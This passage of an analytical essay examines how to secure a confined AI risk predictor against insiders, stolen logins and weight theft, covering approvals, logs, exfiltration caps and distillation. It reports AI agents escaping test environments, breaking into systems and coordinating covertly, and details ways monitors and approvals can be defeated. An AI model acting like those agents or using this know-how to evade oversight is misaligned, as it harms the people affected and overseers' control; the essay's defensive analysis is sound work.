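Linked records also help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. But leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

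OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for serious alerts. It expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A hospital could apply the same rule to a suspicious series of proposals, but this would also stop some legitimate maintenance.

### Human review

People are often poor at reviewing one action at a time. Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session that included one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the company's automatic check blocked it in 89% of cases. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

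Anthropic was testing a product it wanted customers to adopt, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session is still a plausible sign of fatigue. In actual use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of individual requests, though many of these must be harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when they see a whole plan. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

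The hospital's engineer is in a better position than the testers. At the lower false-alarm rate, the eight or so mistaken escalations a month are few enough to read carefully. But an engineer who sees each proposal separately could still miss a pattern, since 15 risky restarts spread over a month may each look like an ordinary mistake. The scaffold should therefore show the engineer earlier proposals about the same server with each new one.

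Coding agents normally ask the user directing them to review escalations, which makes sense when the danger is an overeager agent. But when the user is the attacker, the attacker makes the decision and may also see the explanation. The hospital should send escalations to someone who did not request the change. But in a small hospital, the engineer directing the agent may be the only person on duty who understands the network. The hospital would then have to pay for a second reviewer, delay risky changes until one is available, or accept that this engineer can both query the predictor through the agent and read its explanations.

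## Who inside the organisation can still query the predictor, and what limits them?

The engineer who directs the hospital's agent can query the predictor only indirectly, one maintenance job at a time, but some of the people who build and run the predictor can query it directly. A hospital is unlikely to train such a model itself, so suppose a company runs the predictor for this hospital and many other customers. Confinement stops the customers from querying the predictor directly, but the company's staff still have to test the model, fix it and decide how cautious the guardrail should be, and they can't do all of this without querying it.

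### What each job requires

Staff can have three kinds of access to the predictor. Free-question access lets them ask it anything. Test-set access lets them run a fixed set of questions that other people approved earlier, but not change the questions. Records access lets them read the scaffold's log of proposals, probabilities and verdicts, but not get new forecasts.

Engineers who test and retrain the predictor can do most of their work with fixed test sets. After each retraining, they might run 5,000 past maintenance jobs through the model and check whether about one in 100 of the jobs it scored at 1% went wrong. When they find an error, they need to vary the case to see which detail caused it. They could do this through the agent's form, which lets them change the server or the hour but not ask about anything else.

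The staff who set thresholds need access only to records, not to the predictor. The threshold is part of the scaffold, so they can calculate from last month's stored probabilities how many more jobs a stricter threshold would have escalated.

Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does, have the strongest case for being allowed to ask the predictor anything. But they can often use harmless questions instead. For example, a red team can test whether an agent could hide a question about a toxin recipe in a maintenance proposal by hiding one about a bread recipe, since the trick works the same way for both. Red teams need dangerous questions mainly to test whether the predictor underestimates serious harms.

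| Role | What the job needs | What the person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who test and retrain the predictor | Fixed test sets, and variations on a failed case | Train a private variant of the model |
| Staff who set thresholds | Records | Pick out the plans with the highest scores |
| Red team | Some free questions, for a limited time | Ask for themselves under cover of a test |
| Reviewers of escalated cases | One explanation per case, and records of related proposals | Collect explanations of how systems fail |
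| System administrators | No forecasts or records | Take the scaffold's key and send their own questions |
| Contractors | Usually a fixed test set | Share their login |
| Executives | Summary figures from the records | Order someone to give them access |

An AI agent may also do part of an employee's work with that employee's login. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research on how AI companies use their own models internally, counts AI systems among the users whose access a company has to decide on. If a red-team member's coding agent inherits the right to ask free-form questions, anyone who hijacks the agent gets that right too. The agent should therefore have its own account, with access only to test sets.

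Stix and colleagues also worry about the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. An employee able to rewrite it could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest. The predictor's question templates are a comparable weak point, even though the predictor doesn't follow instructions. Someone who can edit a template can add an outcome of their own, and the scaffold will sign the question and send it. Editing a template therefore needs the same safeguards as asking a free question.

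### Lone employees, stolen logins and suppliers

An engineer at the company with a grudge against the hospital could use a testing session to ask the predictor which outage would take longest to repair, and the question would look like ordinary work. They might also copy the whole model, and none of the controls described here would apply to the copy.

Stix and colleagues mention a "rogue employee" who misuses an internal model directly or tampers with the training of the next one, but their report excludes such cases and concentrates on loss of control over AI and the hidden accumulation of power. The controls they recommend are therefore meant for a somewhat different problem, though most would also apply to this engineer.

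An outsider who steals an employee's login gets that employee's access without passing a background check. The login may belong to someone at another firm, as it reportedly did in one well-known case. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of companies including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

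According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group got in with the credentials of a member who works for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. The group had learned those names from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.

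Anthropic has confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the access occurred. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company was looking into possible access through a vendor's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source, though it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The retellings differ on some details. Tom's Hardware describes the other users as the contractor's colleagues, while Fortune (2026) places them in a private Discord chat.

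If the reports are right, confinement would have closed part of this route. If a predictor answers only requests signed by the scaffold, guessing its address achieves nothing. But a contractor who evaluates the predictor may have a legitimate way to query it. If the contractor could run only a fixed test set, the group would have obtained only that test set.

The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity and asked for simple things such as websites so that Anthropic would not notice it. A reviewer who searched the logs for dangerous requests would have found none, and would have had to notice instead that one contractor's account was active at odd hours or from several places at once. An intruder could use a predictor the same way, asking routine questions about patches for months and asking the harmful question only when they needed the answer.

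### The controls and how to defeat them

Fixed test sets remove a lot of risk with little effort. A program compares each question with an approved list and sends only exact matches to the predictor. The main remaining risk is that whoever writes the list could hide a question about a real attack plan among 5,000 past maintenance jobs. The company can make this harder by accepting only cases with a recorded outcome. An attack that hasn't happened has no recorded outcome, so the insider would have to forge one.

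The red team could get access through a key that expires after four hours and allows 20 questions. Stix and colleagues recommend expiring keys and rate limits, which they adapt from the security of other critical computer systems. A stolen key would soon stop working, and employees who change jobs would not keep their old access. But neither limit would stop a red-team member from requesting a single harmful forecast while the key is valid.

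Two-person approval makes it harder for one person to misuse the predictor, because a colleague has to read each free-form question before the scaffold sends it. Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the dual-control systems that guard nuclear weapons. The control fails if the two people conspire, if the second approves out of habit, or if the request comes from the second person's boss.

Choosing the approver at random helps less if an attacker can withdraw a request and submit it again. Suppose one of ten approvers would go along with the attacker. A single request has a 10% chance of reaching that person, but the chance of reaching them within ten attempts is 65%. The log should therefore include withdrawn requests.

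Stix and colleagues suggest security clearances for staff with full access. Vetting reduces the number of people who might misuse their access, but it also leaves the company with fewer people to hire. A background check can't rule out later changes in an employee's debts or loyalties, and it doesn't stop an outsider with a stolen login.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. An administrator could recalculate them all, so a different team should keep its own copy of the latest fingerprint and update it every few minutes.

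An administrator who sends questions straight to the predictor leaves no entry in the scaffold's log, so the predictor's server should keep its own count. If the server counted 1,640 questions in a day and the scaffold logged 1,632, eight questions bypassed the scaffold. To hide this, the administrator would need control of both systems or an accomplice on the team that runs the other one.

The log is worth stealing because it contains the red team's most dangerous questions, the plans the guardrail blocked, and the probability the predictor gave to each. Someone who can read a year of entries can sort the plans by score without querying the predictor. The team that looks for misuse needs to know who asked what and when, but it rarely needs the probabilities. The company could encrypt them separately and require two people to unlock them. It could also delete old entries, though this would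 make it harder to investigate an insider who worked slowly.

### Letting the predictor judge its own staff

The company could also apply LawZero's refusal rule to its own employees, so that the predictor estimates the harm of each answer before the scaffold releases it. This check could cover every question without a reviewer having to see the answer.

But as with the public, the rule would probably let the engineer with the grudge through, because most people who ask about a server outage have a good reason. The red team would set off alarms constantly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that reviewers see a user's role and duties and look for patterns over many sessions. That would help in both cases, because a question about toxins is normal from a red-team member on a toxin project but strange from someone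 who sets patch thresholds.

Engineers who retrain the predictor are in the best position to defeat this check, because they could train it to give low estimates whenever their own account name appears. To prevent this, the company could run the check on an older version of the predictor, controlled by the team that holds the logs. The older version might be slightly less accurate, but the engineers could not change it.

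### Emergency access

Many organisations keep a sealed emergency account for urgent access when nobody is available to approve it. The company's on-call engineer might need one to query the predictor if the guardrail starts blocking every repair to a hospital's failing network overnight and the engineer has to find out why. Using the account alerts several people at once, access ends after perhaps an hour, and someone reviews everything the next day.

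This arrangement has an unusual weakness when applied to a predictor, because a company can't make someone forget a forecast the way it can often reverse an unauthorised payment or restore a deleted file. An insider could wait for a real emergency, or cause a small one, then read the forecast and accept the consequences of the review.

Usually, though, the hospital's immediate need is permission, which a person can give without a new forecast. An engineer at the hospital could approve the repair by hand and accept the risk, while the company's engineer reads the records to find out why the guardrail blocked it. Emergency powers should therefore let someone overrule the guardrail before they let anyone query the predictor. This is less safe, since the hospital's engineer might approve a repair that really is dangerous.

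### How many queries can people review?

Stix and colleagues propose daily reviews of how staff use internal models. Whether anyone can do this well depends heavily on the number of queries. Suppose that staff send 10,000 queries a day, that one of them is malicious, and that an automatic check flags 90% of malicious queries and 1% of honest ones. The check then flags about 101 queries a day, nearly all of them honest, and a flagged query is malicious only about 0.9% of the time:

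0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the company cuts the total to 200 queries a day and the malicious one is still among them, the check flags about three a day, and about 31% of flagged queries are malicious. The table assumes that a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flagged query.

| Staff queries a day | Malicious queries | Flagged a day | Flagged queries that are malicious | Review time a day |
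|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One a day | 101 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| 200 | One a day | 2.9 | 31% | 58 minutes |
| 200 | One every 50 days | 2.0 | 0.9% | 40 minutes |

The rise to 31% happens only if the malicious person keeps their access when most other people lose it. If malicious queries fall in proportion to the total, as in the last row, a flagged query is no more likely to be malicious than before. The reviewer's work still shrinks from more than four full-time jobs to less than an hour a day, so restricting access makes review practical in both cases.

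But a reviewer who sees about 100 false alarms for each real case may stop reading carefully, as the paid testers did when they approved commands for a coding agent. The company could occasionally add fake suspicious queries to check that the reviewer still catches them.

Fixed test sets further reduce the reviewer's work. If 190 of the 200 queries exactly match an approved list, the reviewer can read all of the other ten without relying on an automatic check.

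Review is also better at catching a long series of questions than a single one. Suppose an insider disguises their questions so well that the check has only a 5% chance of flagging each one. If the flags are independent, a planning loop of 50 questions triggers at least one 92% of the time. An insider who already has a plan and wants only one forecast escapes 95% of the time. Two-person approval is more useful against that insider, since the colleague reads the question before the predictor answers it.

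### When the insider is in charge

A chief executive, unlike an engineer, might be able to order the log team to ignore their queries. Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to the security of unrestricted models. Executives could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could cite national security. Forethought expects that employees would find such demands hard to refuse.

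A leader could benefit from asking a general predictor which directors would vote against them, how a regulator would react to a merger, or how many employees would resign over a decision. None of these questions mentions a crime or a weapon, so a check for dangerous content would probably let them through.

Forethought's main concern is coups, and its scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking. A predictor limited to hospital networks would be little use for seizing power, but one that checks a general office agent would also have to forecast how people and institutions react.

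To limit leaders, Forethought recommends logging the use of unrestricted models, requiring permission from several people, dividing duties among teams, and having a red team try to gain unauthorised access under realistic conditions. These controls have to work against even the most senior staff. For a predictor, this might mean giving one of two approval keys to a board member or someone outside the company, and logging every account.

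A determined leader could still dismiss the people who enforce these rules. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that this becomes harder once they are well established and do little harm to productivity. It adds that no single person can remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight. The argument is plausible for a company with an independent board but weaker for one whose founder controls the votes.

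Forethought also suggests not training any models that lack built-in safeguards. This is difficult for a consequence predictor, which has no refusals of its own and relies entirely on the scaffold for protection. A language model can learn to refuse, so a copy keeps some protection even when someone runs it outside the company's product.

Forethought also gives a reason to doubt confinement itself. It thinks AI companies should usually share strategy capabilities widely, because a group trying to seize power will find it harder if its opponents have the same tools. Confinement makes forecasts scarce, and so more valuable to the few people who can still get them. Forethought warns that if nobody is supposed to have a dangerous capability, its guardrails must be impossible to get round, or a single actor could end up being the only one with it.

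One reply is that leaders are few, while many outsiders might break in and impersonate a trusted employee. Every extra person with access gives outsiders another login to steal, as the reports about Mythos Preview suggest. Whether leaders or outsiders are the greater danger depends on what the predictor is asked. Very few people should be able to get a forecast of whether a toxin recipe works, because it is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. But a forecast of how a parliament would respond to an emergency decree is most dangerous if only one side has it.

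For capabilities that are too risky to publish, Forethought would give access to several independent parties, including board members, auditors and representatives of different political parties, and have more than one body monitor their use. A company could use this arrangement for political questions but keep questions about weapons closed. However, someone would have to decide which questions are political, and the company's leaders would want to influence that decision.

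### What companies disclose

AI companies publish little about who can use their internal models. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety policy mentioned insider risk and committed the company to stronger protection against it as its models became more capable. OpenAI's framework covered significant AI agents that the company used only internally. Twenty companies had also signed international commitments to invest in safeguards against insiders who might take unreleased weights. An outsider can't learn from any of these commitments how many employees can query a particular model or whether anyone reads the logs.

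Stix and colleagues also cited evidence that AI companies were not monitoring internal use at the time. That has changed somewhat, since OpenAI has published figures on an automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions during internal work. But the owner of a consequence predictor would have to monitor employees' queries, which this reviewer does not cover.

### What the law requires

Most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a system to others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments and the public therefore see little of what companies do with models before release. The public can discover problems in a released product and press the company to fix them, but this doesn't happen with an internal model. Outsiders would not query a confined predictor directly, so they would be unlikely to notice its misuse.

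The gap may be smaller than that suggests. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and concluded that "deploy" could in most cases be read to cover internal use. A company could still argue for a narrower reading.

California's *SB 53* (2025) is more explicit. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

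An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers made those summaries confidential and removed assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

SB 53 would probably not cover much insider misuse of a predictor. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a chemical weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an employee who asks for a forecast and then carries out a cyberattack on a hospital themselves seems to fall outside the definition.

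The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the law does not list unauthorised queries as a separate kind. Access like that reported for Mythos Preview would apparently not qualify, since nobody is known to have taken the weights or hurt anyone.

The law might not apply to the predictor's owner. LawZero's known funding is far below the revenue threshold. A larger company that made a predictor from one of its own general models would have to count the computing power used for the original model, but it might argue that a system that returns only probabilities lacks the "generality of output" in the law's definition.

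California also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The person who reviews the predictor's logs would probably qualify, but an engineer with no safety duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the whistleblower every month. They must also share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses. This exception matters if the log shows the chief executive's own queries.

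New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market. One of its recitals exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A confined predictor used as a guardrail to approve every action of a commercial agent is arguably essential to that service, so the exemption might not cover it.

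California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers. A contractor who reported colleagues for sharing a login to the predictor could therefore be better protected in the EU than in California, if the sharing breached the Act.

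## What does a thief gain from the predictor's weights?

Permissions and logs restrain the company's staff because their questions have to pass through the company's machines, which isn't true for someone who has copied the weights, the learned numbers that make up the predictor. A thief can ask anything on their own computer, see the probability instead of a one-word verdict, and ask again a second later. They can delete the threshold and run the planning loop described earlier with no limit on blocks. They can also train the model further, for example on records of past attacks, to improve the forecasts they care about.

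The owner would not see any of this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the same problem with models that anyone can download. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban their accounts because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees. The owner of a stolen predictor has no account to ban. The copy will keep working even if the owner changes its keys and fixes the flaw that let the thief in.

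Theft also weakens the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows 1 in 500 harmful proposals. Someone who steers an agent and has to stop after three blocked proposals has about a 0.6% chance of getting a harmful one through. With a stolen copy, they could score 5,000 harmful proposals in private, expect to find about ten that the guardrail would allow, and have the agent propose only those. The owner could retrain the predictor, but only after learning of the theft, and a new version trained on much the same data would probably repeat many of the old mistakes.

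### What the thief would still need

Computing power is a minor obstacle for a well-funded thief. A terabyte of weights roughly fills the memory of one server with eight high-end AI chips, and cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour. The rental bill might deter a lone amateur but not a criminal group. The thief also avoids the far larger cost of training a leading model, an investment that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts in the billions of dollars.

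The question format could cause a thief more trouble. LawZero's training data distinguish claims from facts, so a badly worded question might return the probability that somebody would say a plan works rather than the probability that it works. But the thief could try different wordings on questions with known answers until the results looked right. The format might also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people, and that someone can share some of it in a brief conversation.

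The thief hardly needs the scaffold, because it mainly restricts questions. A short program that sends questions and sorts the answers would be enough.

Lack of current data is the thief's most serious limitation, though only for some attacks. Without the hospital's inventory and monitoring data, a thief can use the predictor to learn which kinds of server failure tend to disrupt hospitals, but not whether this hospital's backup works. An attacker who is already inside the network can collect the missing facts. For a question about a toxin, most of the relevant facts may already be in the training data. A stolen copy's forecasts about software also get worse as companies replace that software, but its forecasts about toxins stay accurate longer because the chemistry doesn't change.

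### Ways to steal the weights

An outsider could break in over the network. A 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues lists 38 kinds of attack on model weights and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers. It estimates, for example, that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a known kind of weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80% chance. In 2025, TIME's *Exclusive Report* covered an investigation by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Officials and datacenter operators told Gladstone about an attack on a leading US company's AI datacenter in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article does not name the company or say whether the attackers took weights.

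An insider with permission to copy the weights may not need to break in. That permission is much more dangerous than permission to ask the predictor questions, and far fewer people need it. Developers have not always kept the two separate. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that some developers' weights are still on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expects this to become rarer. In 2024, RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access to them. In 2025, Anthropic began requiring two people to authorise certain sensitive actions.

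A company that rents its computers also depends on the cloud provider's staff for security. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether Anthropic's security standard covers theft by employees of Amazon and Google. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. People consulted for the post doubted that the cloud companies fit that exception.

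A supplier can, however, have access to a model without having its weights. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report confirms an incident that is probably the one Bloomberg described in April. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that an outside tip exposed the breach and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of hearing about the breach, which it could not have done if they had held a copy of the weights.

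An AI agent could also steal the weights. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An agent with the same skills could look for a model to copy. Anthropic acknowledges three incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. All these models were running with reduced safeguards, so ordinary agents may be less likely to do the same.

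The predictor is less likely to steal its own weights, because it has no tools and only returns numbers. The agent it checks and any coding agents that maintain its servers are the greater concern. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting leading models, treat an AI that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. They expect defences against states to help here too, but their first draft has no measures specific to this threat.

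### The security levels developers have reached

RAND's 2024 study also set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. According to the summary in *Security*, level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the theft a priority. RAND said at the time that developers had not widely adopted its most urgent recommendations but could do so within about a year.

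Two years later, the leading companies were apparently still around the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the assessments, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

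Anthropic's statements are consistent with this. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. ynet's *Fears in the US*, a Hebrew-language article, reports that Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. It also notes that the Financial Times report gives no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

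RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for level 3 and estimates that a developer could introduce them in 6 to 12 months. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. That level is meant to protect against an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

A commercial guardrail would also have trouble meeting the draft standard, which requires a network with no outside connections. A predictor that checks a hospital's agent, for example, has to receive proposals from the hospital. The predictor's owner could adopt many of the draft's controls, but could not meet the standard as written while serving customers over the internet.

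A predictor good enough to guard the leading agents would probably attract the same thieves as those agents, and LawZero has far less money to spend on security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Confinement could also make theft more tempting, because it closes nearly all the other ways of extracting the predictor's abilities. Anthropic's risk report argues that closing those other ways makes stealing a model's weights comparatively more attractive.

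### How little has to leave the building

One defence against theft is to cap how much data the predictor's server can send out each day, and confinement makes this defence much stronger. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacenter, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they broke in. Anthropic already uses controls of this kind. An ordinary AI service has to set the cap high because its customers need long answers.

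A confined predictor needs to return only verdicts, so its outgoing data can be capped at a low rate. If a large service returns a million two-byte verdicts a day, the cap could be 2 megabytes a day. At that rate, a thief would need 500,000 days, or nearly 1,400 years, to extract a one-terabyte model. A chatbot that sends a million 2,000-byte answers a day would need a cap a thousand times higher, and a thief could extract the same model in 500 days.

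A thief would compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink a language model by a factor of 16 to 100 and, after some further training to repair it, lose little of its ability. The paper demonstrates 16-fold compression on a small model. The highest figures are less certain because they are based on how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals. The table shows the effect on a one-terabyte predictor.

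| What leaves each day | Amount | Time to send the weights | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million verdicts | 2 MB | 500,000 days | 31,250 days | 5,000 days |
| The same, with a page of explanation for 4% of them | 122 MB | 8,200 days | 510 days | 82 days |
| A million chatbot answers | 2 GB | 500 days | 31 days | 5 days |

Even in the thief's best case, stealing the model through bare verdicts would take almost 14 years. The risk is greater in the second row, where one escalated proposal in 25 comes with a 3,000-character explanation. These explanations make up 98% of the outgoing data and cut the shortest time to under three months. The owner could reduce the outgoing data by having the predictor pick from a numbered list of causes and letting a weaker model outside the secure area write the page for the engineer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes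 a similar arrangement, in which the most capable models answer a weaker "gateway" model in a limited number of bits.

A thief who needs more time is also more likely to be caught. If the owner has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs five days succeeds 95% of the time, one who needs 82 days succeeds 44% of the time, and one who needs 5,000 days has practically no chance.

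These figures favor the thief in one respect, because they assume that every byte carries stolen data and that the thief can read all of it. If every byte did carry stolen data, the guardrail would return nonsense to its customers, who would soon notice. The owner could also have a separate device reject anything except the three valid verdicts. Each message could then carry at most 1.58 bits instead of 16, which would multiply all the times in the first row by about ten. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such fixed formats, along with a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming one, as verdicts already do.

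The figures also depend on how carefully the system is built. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the server's software. The code that turns probabilities into verdicts also has to sit on the predictor's side of the cap. In the hospital's design, each proposal produces eight probabilities, and sending them out at two bytes each would take eight times as much data as sending a verdict.

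The predictor must also be large. Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap works only if the model is much bigger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A thief could extract a specialised 500-megabyte predictor in 250 days at the rate for bare verdicts, or in about 16 days after 16-fold compression. Small secrets are harder still to protect. A typical 32-byte signing key would fit into 16 two-byte messages, and an intruder with that key could query the predictor without stealing it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) similarly concludes that statistical checks on a model's answers can slow the theft of a whole model but can't protect small secrets.

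A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the thief has no physical access. The cap also doesn't cover the backups, the computers that trained the model, or the connection that technicians use to repair the server. The owner has to move a terabyte to install each new version. Thiergart and colleagues would have companies move anything above the cap on encrypted physical media, which a courier or technician could steal, although the thief would also need the key.

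### Imitating the predictor

A thief who can't get the weights might train their own model on the predictor's answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their models. A model trained this way learns only what the answers reveal, so it gives the thief less than a copy of the weights, which can do everything the original can. Brown and colleagues note that such models usually perform much worse than the original.

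Companies nevertheless seem to find imitation worthwhile. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes large unauthorised distillation campaigns to several Chinese AI developers. The company counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by operators linked to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million by Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, so they deserve some caution, but the company describes the methods in considerable detail.

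Most of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer, because a model learns more from those steps than from conclusions alone. Anthropic also says that the copies don't inherit Claude's safeguards. It found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

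That last finding is the best reason to doubt that narrow questions protect a predictor. If reasoning about patches carries over to toxins, an imitator could learn something dangerous from maintenance jobs. But a verdict contains no reasoning. If all 151 million exchanges had returned one of three verdicts, they would have carried at most 30 megabytes. At one bit per character, answers of 3,000 characters each would have carried roughly 57 gigabytes.

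The hospital's form also limits what an imitator can ask. Even someone who collected a verdict on all 192,000 possible jobs would have only a table of which jobs the guardrail stops. The table could help them get past the guardrail, but it would not show how likely each job is to cause an outage. An imitator would learn more from a coding agent's verdicts, which cover a much wider range of actions.

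Explanations are the weak point here too, because they contain reasoning. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful at around 10,000 transcripts, if the copy measurably improves. A hospital that receives eight explanations a month would need about a century to collect that many. But the company that runs the predictor would hold the explanations sent to all its customers, and a thief who stole them could start training immediately.

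Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. It also saw the developer Zhipu give up on copying Fable's hacking abilities and switch to models with weaker safeguards. Both suggest that restricted access deters imitators. However, Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects, and an imitator who moves to an easier target may still get most of what they wanted.

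### Many copies or one service?

If a predictor serves as a guardrail for many companies' agents, its owner can either install a copy at each customer's site or keep it in one place and have customers send their proposals over the internet.

Copies held at customers' sites are much easier to steal than weights kept by a central service. If each site has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year and the thefts are independent, 200 sites have an 87% chance of at least one. One theft is enough, because the thief can pass the weights on. A central service would attract more determined attackers, but it would have to be extraordinarily careless to face that much risk of theft. It also has only one site to defend, whereas few hospitals could meet even level 3. Distributing copies also undermines the cap on outgoing data, because the owner has to send every customer the whole terabyte.

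Encryption only partly solves this. Some AI chips can keep a model encrypted except while they are computing with it, so that the machine's administrator can't read the weights. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that the makers of current chips don't claim to protect against physical attacks. A hospital that holds the machine, or a thief who carries it out of the building, has the physical access needed for such attacks.

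The owner could also put a different hidden mark in each copy to identify which site a leaked copy came from. Brown and colleagues found that such marks take few resources to add and survive tampering reasonably well. They might deter an employee who expects investigators to trace the leak, but they don't help the owner recover a stolen model.

Giving each hospital its own copy of the predictor protects privacy better than running a central service. A hospital with its own copy never has to tell anyone which of its servers lack patches. With a central service, it sends out that information with every proposal, and a single break-in could expose the weaknesses of all 200 hospitals. ekr (2026) points out in *AI security policy* that customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider with their data and with the answers. The service could delete each proposal after scoring it, but then it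 could not spot someone who spreads suspicious proposals over several accounts or hospitals.

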